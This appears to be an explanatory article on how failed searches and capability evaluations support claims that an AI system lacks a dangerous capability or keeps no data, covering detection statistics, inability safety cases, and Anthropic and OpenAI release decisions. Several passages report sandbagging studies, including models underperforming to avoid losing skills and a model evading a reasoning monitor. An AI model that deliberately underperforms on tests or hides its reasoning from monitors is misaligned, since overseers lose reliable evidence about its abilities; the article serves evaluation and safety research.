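# Evidence that an AI system lacks a capability or has kept no data

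## What a failed search can show

An absence claim is a statement that an AI system cannot do something, does not contain something or has not kept something. Developers make such claims before they release a model, for instance that the model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. They also make them in court, when a publisher alleges that a model holds copies of its books, and to customers who want to know what happens to the text they type. The evidence is usually a search that found nothing. For example, testers tried to get a dangerous answer and did not get it, or an engineer queried a database and found no match. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the search's detection probability, which is the chance that it would have found the thing if it were there. People who cite failed searches seldom report that probability.

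### Four claims and five places

A claim of no capability is about what a model can do. A claim of no stored copy is about what the system contains, including its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what a model outputs. Researchers call it memorisation when the weights store training text in a form the model can reproduce. A claim of no use in training is about what the developer did with some data, and a claim of no retention is about what the company keeps after using the data.

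One of these claims can be true without the others, so proving one does not settle the rest. A developer can train a model on a novel, and the model may still be unable to reproduce a line of it. A model can also reproduce a passage from a novel even if the developer never used the novel itself, because reviewers and fans had quoted the passage across the web.

Readers most often go wrong on claims about retention, because data can stay in several places at once. When a customer sends a prompt to a hosted model, the server may hold it in a cache, a short-term store, so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. The company may write the prompt to a log. Staff may copy it into a training set, perhaps as de-identified data, with names and account links removed but the content kept. Training on that set may leave parts of the prompt in the weights. The company may also send the prompt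 to an outside service, such as a search engine that the model calls.

A company can truthfully deny that data is in one place while storing it in another. OpenAI's terms for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, are an example. OpenAI's *Your data* states that since March 2023 the company has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. This does not mean that OpenAI keeps no API data. The same document lists two stores in which the data may remain: abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, and "application state", which some features need in order to work. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces an OpenAI clause under which the company may keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days.

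A claim that no data is kept can be checked only if it specifies the store, the type of data and the period. Even "zero data retention" can have exceptions. A footnote to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* exempts images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting under any arrangement. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was also testing a system in August 2026 that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal. With this system, OpenAI would hold no customer content but would still receive information derived from it. Anthropic instead required 30 days of retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

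### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software even once, it has the ability to do so, however often it fails later. But a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats this asymmetry as the core difficulty of AI testing.

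Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can determine whether a test finds a capability. GPT-4 looked incapable of playing the video game Minecraft until researchers built Voyager, a program that connected the model to the game, and it then played well. Google DeepMind's researchers gave a Gemini model a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a New Guinea language with very few speakers, and the model translated sentences from it. Without the books, the model would have scored zero on a test of Kalamang, and that score would have misled anyone who wanted to know what a user who had the books could do with the model.

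A model may also deliberately perform below its ability on a test, or its developer may design it to do so. This is called sandbagging. CeSIA describes an experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 did worse than they could on arithmetic when the experimenters gave them information that a high score would lead to the removal of their skills. The result shows that these models could sandbag, but not how often any model does so unprompted. Developers also have a motive to sandbag, since some rules attach extra duties to models above a capability threshold.

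*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) takes the strictest position, arguing that no evaluation can set an upper bound on what a system can do because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited its best performance. It concedes that when the worry is misuse by people, testers need only cover what people could elicit, which is less than everything the system might do. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also treats the highest level of danger found in tests as only a lower bound, but then considers how likely a given set of tests is to miss a system that has crossed a threshold. That probability is useful because it helps quantify how strongly a failed search supports the conclusion that a capability is absent.

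### The arithmetic of an empty search

Suppose that, before anyone searches, there is a 30% chance that an AI system has a given capability or has kept data. In 1,000 such cases, the capability or data is present in 300. A good search, which detects it 90% of the time when it is present, misses it in 30 of those cases. Searches in the other 700 cases also find nothing, so 730 come back empty, and the capability or data is present in about 4% of those. A poor search, which detects it only 20% of the time, misses it in 240 cases. Then 940 searches come back empty, and the capability or data is present in about 26% of those, only slightly below the original 30%.

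In general, the chance that the thing is present after an empty search is

π(1−d) / (π(1−d) + 1−π).

How likely the thing was before the search matters as much as the search itself. If there was strong reason to expect it, say π = 0.9, a good search (d = 0.9) that finds nothing still leaves a 47% chance that it is there. More searches help only if they have different weaknesses. Ten independent searches with d = 0.2 miss the thing about 11% of the time, so they do nearly as well as one search with d = 0.9. Ten searches that share a blind spot, such as ten runs of the same keyword list over the same files, do no better than one.

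The formula assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. This is reasonable for a capability, since a model that cannot do a task will not do it by accident. It is not reasonable for vaguer questions, such as whether a model is acceptably safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a more general version, which it applies to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead breaks safe models 85% of the time, a failure cuts those odds by only a third, even though the success rate against unsafe models is unchanged. Kaur's figures are illustrative, but they show that a high attack success rate, the number testers usually advertise, is not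 enough to interpret a failed attack.

Testers can measure d directly with a positive control, which means running the same search on cases where they know the thing is present and counting how often they find it. For a capability, the control is a reference model that has the skill. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report the resulting detection rate. A control can also overstate d, because a model that recognises a test and holds back will be harder to catch than the reference model was. In document searches, the corresponding figure is recall, the share of the relevant items that a search finds, and litigants dispute it when one side wants to search the other's chat logs.

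### Zero successes in n trials

A capability is seldom all or nothing. A model may solve a task once in a hundred attempts, or once in a million. A tester who sees only failures therefore wants to know which success rates are still possible.

Let p be the chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n. The highest success rate consistent with n failures at 95% confidence comes from setting this chance equal to 5%, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, (1−p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it for samples above 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula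 is safer. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated AI evaluation, reports no false alarms among 20 components and correctly gives 13.9% as the upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

Failing 300 times in 300 attempts is compatible with a success rate of 1%. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 97% chance (0.9999^300) of failing all 300. Whether such a low rate matters in practice depends on how easily someone can try again. A person who can make 10,000 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

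Kaur does the same calculation for the public test suites that developers use to check for harmful outputs. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True rate per trial | Clean trials needed to rule it out at 95% | Chance of a clean run in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
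| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The suites therefore detect common harms well but are nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur also calculates when a harm becomes too rare for testing to help much. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, then for any rate below roughly 1 in 70,000, a clean run cannot even double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate. Kaur claims only that nobody has ruled out a category of weapon falling below that threshold, not that any particular category does.

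The 95% in these bounds means that a model with a true rate of 1% would fail 300 times in a row only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that statement needs a prior, just as the formula for the empty search did. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the upper bound as a cautious input to a later calculation, because a figure that looks cautious at one step can produce bad decisions at the next. It recommends stating what one believes and how uncertain it is instead.

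Kaur compares two possible results of a 520-prompt test meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. A run with no harmful outputs provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model at 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520. This is compatible with the asymmetry between success and failure, which concerns whether the model can produce the output at all. On that question, Kaur agrees with the sceptics that a reproduced output almost settles the matter, while a clean run is weak evidence if successes are rare. Much of the disagreement over whether evaluations can bound a capability disappears once these two questions are separated. A test can bound how often a model succeeds under one fixed procedure, but that bound does not apply to what the model could do under a better procedure.

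### Absence as a statistical test

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided test. Someone must first name a threshold p₀, the success rate above which the capability would matter. The evaluator then runs n independent trials, counts k successes, and may claim absence only if a model with a success rate of p₀ or higher would rarely succeed k times or fewer. "Absent" therefore means a success rate below p₀. The paper applies the test to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited negative results rested on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

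If the evaluator allows no successes and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, the clean-run rule applies and the test needs at least the number of trials in the table, which is about 300 for a threshold of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. With only this minimum, a model well below the threshold can still fail. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, ten times below a threshold of 1%, will succeed at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time and so fail the test. If the evaluator allows one success, the test needs 473 trials, and the same model passes 92% of the time.

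Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator weighs the evidence after every trial and stops once it suffices. They report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials, on average, when the capability is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model and a 20% risk of wrongly failing one. Under the stopping formula in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), which covers the same classical test, the evaluator can stop after 307 trials without a success, compared with 473 trials for the fixed design. A single success prolongs the test considerably. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping whenever the count looks good will clear too many models.

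Testing many capabilities further increases the number of trials each one needs, because each test is another chance of a false all-clear. The simplest correction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, each capability needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

### Where independence fails

These calculations multiply (1−p) by itself n times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. In AI testing they often aren't, because benchmark writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the others. Kaur applies the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1,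 the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred trials are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on p rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, though the correlation certainly raises the bound.

Repeated sampling from one prompt has the same defect. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The card therefore supports a rate per prompt but doesn't give the rate per response, which is the one users experience. The problem is worse with skilled attackers. By Kaur's accounting, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with another operator or another random seed.

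Sandbagging is the extreme case. If a model recognises the test and holds back throughout, all 300 failures have the same cause, and together they are no stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than one failure would be.

Graders introduce a separate error. Testers often have another language model judge the answers, and if that judge misses half of the successes, the highest true success rate consistent with finding none doubles. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes estimating the judge's error rates on a small set of answers labelled by people and tightening the pass mark accordingly. The test becomes stricter when there are fewer labels, and a better judge reduces the required sample.

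### Sampling and exhaustive search

A sample supports a claim about the population it came from, so 300 failures on a benchmark put an upper limit on the success rate for prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attackers may write prompts much closer to the benchmarks, and there is no large public collection of their attempts to check against.

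Even a very large search depends on assumptions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) set out in advance a rule for concluding, from about 700,000 samples, that no new type of problem occurs at a rate above 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. A type at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 1 in 200 chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The rule allows for at most ten such types, for a total risk of error of 5%. It also assumes that the procedure recognises every type that appears ten times or more, so d is 1 in the terms used above, and the threshold is only as reliable as that assumption.

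A claim about every case is harder still to support. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) distinguish a model's average performance over a known distribution, which sampling can estimate, from its correctness over an entire family of tasks. A model might add every pair of numbers correctly except for a handful that nobody tried. They prove that for broad classes of models, no feasible number of questions asked from outside the model can rule this out unless the tester knows something about the model's structure that links the untested cases to the tested ones. The same limit applies to showing that a capability is absent, since a model may fail on every prompt but a few.

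There are two ways around this problem. First, a system's structure may rule out the ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that anyone who knows how GPT-2, an early text model, was built can conclude that it cannot process audio. Second, a search can cover everything if the material is finite. Nobody can try every prompt, but a company can check every row of a log or every document in a training set. Replay, which means running a system again from its recorded inputs to check that they account for its recorded outputs, also requires a complete record. Even a complete search can miss data if it looks for exact matches and the text survives in paraphrase, or if a backup lies outside the files the company chose to open.

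Whoever claims an absence usually gains from an empty result, so it matters who chooses the search. CeSIA warns that companies may design evaluations their own systems are likely to pass, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass. An opponent would try other prompts and open other files, so an empty result from a search the claimant designed alone deserves a lower d than the same result from a search the opponent helped design.

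## Ruling out dangerous capabilities before release

When a company releases a new model with only its usual safeguards, it is relying on the model being too weak to do serious harm. An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even with no safeguards. Developers had mostly published test scores and let readers draw that conclusion. In November 2024, researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote out the full argument for cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a tree of claims, each with its evidence and the ways it could turn out false.

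Safety cases come from engineering, where they are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. The AI template covers only the decision to release.

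### From a risk to a test score

The top claim in the template is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet convert test scores into a reliable probability of harm. They split cyberattacks into familiar types, which testers can try, and new types that nobody has thought of. Even a complete inability argument covers only the familiar types. For new types, they rely on monitoring after release and on the company withdrawing the model if something goes wrong. They concede that harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If people can download the weights, the company cannot withdraw the model at all.

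For familiar attacks, the developer first chooses risk models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person without technical skills uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to rule out uplift, which here means that the system raises that person to the level of a more skilled attacker. Testers only need to examine the easiest risk models, because a system too weak for those should also be too weak for harder ones.

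This assumes that the developer's list includes every route that matters, and that what is hard for people is hard for the system. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list may be incomplete without help from national authorities. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think developers might be able to justify the assumption when the concern is human misuse, provided their experts can find every route an attacker could find. That condition is hard to meet if the attacker is a state. They think the assumption is much harder to justify for a system acting on its own, which may notice routes that no human has.

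Nobody can test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so testers use proxy tasks. The template's examples are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string hidden on a target computer. Grading is easy, since the model either finds the string or doesn't. Testers assume that a model that fails the exercise would also fail the real attack. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this follows only if the attack requires the skill being tested. If there is another way to do the damage, failing the exercise is only weak evidence that the model can't do it.

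OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a technical report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one test it describes, testers gave Astra a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra failed to build a working attack. Astra then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to run code of its choice. ExploitGym, another test in the report, does not count this kind of success, because its rules require the model to use the assigned flaw. That rule makes sense for comparing models, but a developer who used the score as evidence that a model can't build attacks would be counting some successful attacks as failures.

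Testers also need a threshold, the score at which a model would count as providing uplift. To set it, they have to know how non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices would do on the same exercises with only a search engine. The best way to find out is to test such people, though volunteers may lack the motives and constraints of real criminals. Because the developer usually chooses both the exercises and the pass mark, Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate those choices.

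The results must then fall below the threshold in every relevant way of using the model. An attacker with some programming skill could build an agent around the model that can do more than the model can in a chat window, so testing only one setup can miss the danger. Testers can also make mistakes in running a test or reading its results, so the template prescribes independent review. Even if the model fails every attempt, the test only puts an upper limit on its success rate.

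Finally, the developer must argue that elicitation was good enough. How hard testers must try depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest effort may be enough for a novice, but for a state, testers should add tools, agent software and fine-tuning, and keep refining until further work brings little improvement. Even then, other people may know of unpublished improvements, and a state may own a private collection of software flaws to train a model on. When the risk is misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think developers can partly compensate by giving testers more than any user will have, such as a version of the model without safety training. When the risk is a model causing harm on its own, they know of no current way to justify assuming that elicitation was good enough.

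A model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, would defeat this step. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They proposed checking for it with fine-tuning, reasoning that a model could hardly keep a skill hidden through further training on worked examples. OpenAI has since used fine-tuning to draw out dangerous capabilities in its gpt-oss models. A later model, Astra, can sandbag when told to. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught under 11% of the sandbagged questions, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra hid nothing on the same test when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor, but OpenAI concluded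 that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try to sandbag covertly.

The conclusion follows only if every step holds. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If each of the five steps (risk models, proxy tasks, threshold, results and elicitation) independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 59%. If any step fails, the developer hasn't demonstrated that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

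### Close to the threshold

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, its summary of the paper, calls the argument good and indicative for systems of low enough capability, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is a score of 50% and weak elicitation has hidden 15 points of ability. A model that scored 10% could have reached 25%, still below the threshold, but one that scored 40% could have reached 55%, which would make the conclusion false. An error in the threshold can also make the conclusion false, and sandbagging becomes a more serious possibility as models improve. For stronger systems, the institute expects developers to argue from safeguards, although they will usually still need some inability claim, such as that the system cannot cause harm intentionally.

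Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter rule, under which developers would publish and justify every assumption, outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they fell short. They also believe that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified today, so their rule would halt much current work. The AI Security Institute accepts an argument with known gaps as long as the model is far from the threshold. That seems reasonable for weak models, but it requires defining how far is far enough, and the institute gives no figure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar argument, does not claim that a case of this form would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

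### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

A developer that cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability can treat the model as though it were dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes this approach. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore has to show that the capability is absent to avoid the stronger safeguards, although it also judges whether it has done so.

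In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to which Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because it had not ruled out a dangerous capability. The threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established whether Opus 4 crossed this threshold. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic therefore released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with classifiers that block a narrow range of help with biological weapons and with tighter security around the weights. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter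 Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist build a far more destructive weapon.

Anthropic also published a system card with results from expert red-teaming, virology tasks and an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Primers • Claude 4*, a secondary account, reports scores of 25% without the model and 63% with it, each plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk.

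With groups this small, the uplift estimate of 2.53 is very uncertain. If the true scores lay anywhere within those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3. The trial could not show that the uplift was below 2.8, and Anthropic did not claim that it had. The same imprecision affects the trial's estimate of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was released alongside Opus 4. Anthropic nevertheless concluded, from this and other tests, that Sonnet 4 fell short of the threshold.

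Outsiders could read the scores but could not check whether the tests matched the danger, because Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. This hardly matters for a decision to add safeguards, but it matters more for the same report's finding that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4. The policy required that finding for any release under ASL-3, so even a company that "could not rule out" that its model had reached one threshold had to claim that the model had not reached the next.

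OpenAI used nearly the same words about cyberattacks on 7 August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, citing internal evaluations from the preceding days and expert assessments, but gave no test results. No customer could use the model yet, but OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model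 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary.

By 1 September OpenAI was saying that Astra had the capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the system card two days later supplied the evidence missing in August. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two zero-days. The strongest evidence came from trials in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack on a browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra broke the public release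 after 12 more hours. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular, an outside company, found less capability than OpenAI's own experts did. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI records that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class. Differences in elicitation may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. A developer who had seen only the model's failures in Irregular's tests might have concluded that Astra fell short of Critical.

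OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks because the products' users may still be exposed. The products' makers can confirm the flaws that OpenAI reported to them, but everyone else has to trust the company. The threshold also refers to "many" systems, whereas the expert trials describe one browser and one operating system. If OpenAI overstated Astra's ability, though, the result is unnecessary safeguards. Its case for releasing the model now rests on those safeguards, as the AI Security Institute had expected for stronger systems. This change came quickly, since OpenAI had deployed its first model at the High level, one below Critical, only in February. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that plans based on waiting for early signs of a capability depend on a long enough gap before the dangerous version arrives, and that nobody can predict how long the gap will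 be.

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as probably crossed. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that CB-2 had not been crossed, but acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

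By then Anthropic had changed its policy. According to *Section 2*, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, which the company publishes in regular Risk Reports. Under the 2025 rule, doubt was enough to trigger safeguards. Under an overall assessment, the company decides how much the doubt matters, so it is harder to say who has to prove what. Outsiders can read the reasoning in these reports, but they have fewer hard results to check it against. According to the notes, Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview involved judgement calls because the model had reached the top of many concrete tests. A test can't show that a model lacks a capability if the model gets full marks on it. Anthropic had already conceded for Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out another threshold was becoming harder and required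 assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### A trial that found no significant difference

Companies depend on judgement partly because they have little direct evidence about what people can do with a model. Goemans and colleagues think the lack of reliable uplift data weakens any inability argument. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in 2025, it listed one uplift trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory.

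Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and assessors graded the samples without knowing which group they came from. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

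The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the models gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but far fewer people finished. They calculate that with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone had thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect, the null result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%, assuming a 5% rate of false alarms.

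Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The group with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps build on one another, so these are not 21 separate findings. A statistical model that pools all five tasks estimates an uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Hong and colleagues fitted this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than an analysis fixed in advance. Even so, "a modest benefit, possibly none" is a fairer summary than "no effect".

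The trial tested for superiority, which means assuming that the models make no difference and checking whether the data contradict that assumption. To show that an effect is absent, an investigator has to assume instead that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and check whether the data contradict that. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. A safety claim needs only the one-sided form, a non-inferiority test, because it doesn't matter for safety if the models make novices worse. The investigator has to choose the margin beforehand, like the threshold in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test.

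With a 5% accepted risk of wrongly clearing the models, the one-sided upper limit from the trial's main result is about 2.3, so the trial fails to show that the models less than doubled the completion rate. It would pass with a margin of 2.8, the figure from Anthropic's trial, but Anthropic applied that figure to scores on written plans, and it may have little relevance to laboratory work. The margin has to be chosen first because it can decide the verdict.

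A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing:

n = 6.18 × [(1−p)/p + (1−q)/q] / (ln M − ln R)²

Here p and q are the completion rates in the two groups, M is the margin and R is the true ratio between the rates. If 6.6% of people complete the tasks and the models make no difference (R = 1), ruling out a doubling takes about 370 people per group, nearly five times as many as took part. If the models multiply the rate by 1.4, it takes about 1,170 per group. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce these numbers, because more people would finish.

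Even a trial of that size would cover only the models and users in it. In this trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since users will become more skilled and the tools will improve. Developers have also released much stronger models since August 2025.

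### Do the reports support the conclusions?

Critics often complain that evaluation reports give many scores and then a verdict, with little to connect them. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, for example, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how exactly the company had reached its conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi make a statistical version of the complaint in their criticism of published negative results. The complaint matters most for findings that a model lacks a capability, and the Astra system card contains two such findings alongside its Critical finding on cyberattacks.

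One of OpenAI's conclusions is that Astra does not reach the Critical level in biology. At that level, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Astra fell short of the threshold in all four tests OpenAI relied on. Where OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse, the table gives the better of the two results.

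| Test | Astra's result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a gene-delivery virus assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which mammals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Three of the tests are new, and OpenAI says that setting a threshold for each is difficult. It chose the thresholds partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. No model is known to have the Critical capability, so nobody can run a positive control to check that these tests would detect it. OpenAI also cautions that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what its models can do. A lower bound was enough to show that Astra is dangerous in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI's conclusion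 holds only if any ability the tests missed is smaller than the gap between Astra's measured ability and the threshold, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the tests missed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model before release, found that two versions of Astra were the first models to produce workable protein designs within its limits on time and computing power. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, but it shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of proxy tasks.

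The other finding is that Astra falls short of the High level in AI self-improvement. In one of the tests supporting this, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research (78.05%). OpenAI describes this score as below its threshold, but the text does not give the threshold. With only 41 problems, the score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a reader would need the threshold to judge whether Astra is clearly below it.

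Companies have good reason not to publish everything, because a detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon would itself help someone build it. OpenAI showed its biological threat scenarios to selected third parties instead. Companies also don't rely on raw scores alone, and some of their corrections go against their own commercial interest. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%. Much of the shortfall came from refusals, so OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The score rose to 90%, and OpenAI kept Astra at the High level for biology as a precaution. Both "cannot rule out" decisions also placed burdens on the companies that made them, and neither company waited for proof of danger. Anthropic adds that assessing a model takes longer as it nears a threshold, so a company that waited for certainty would act too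 late.

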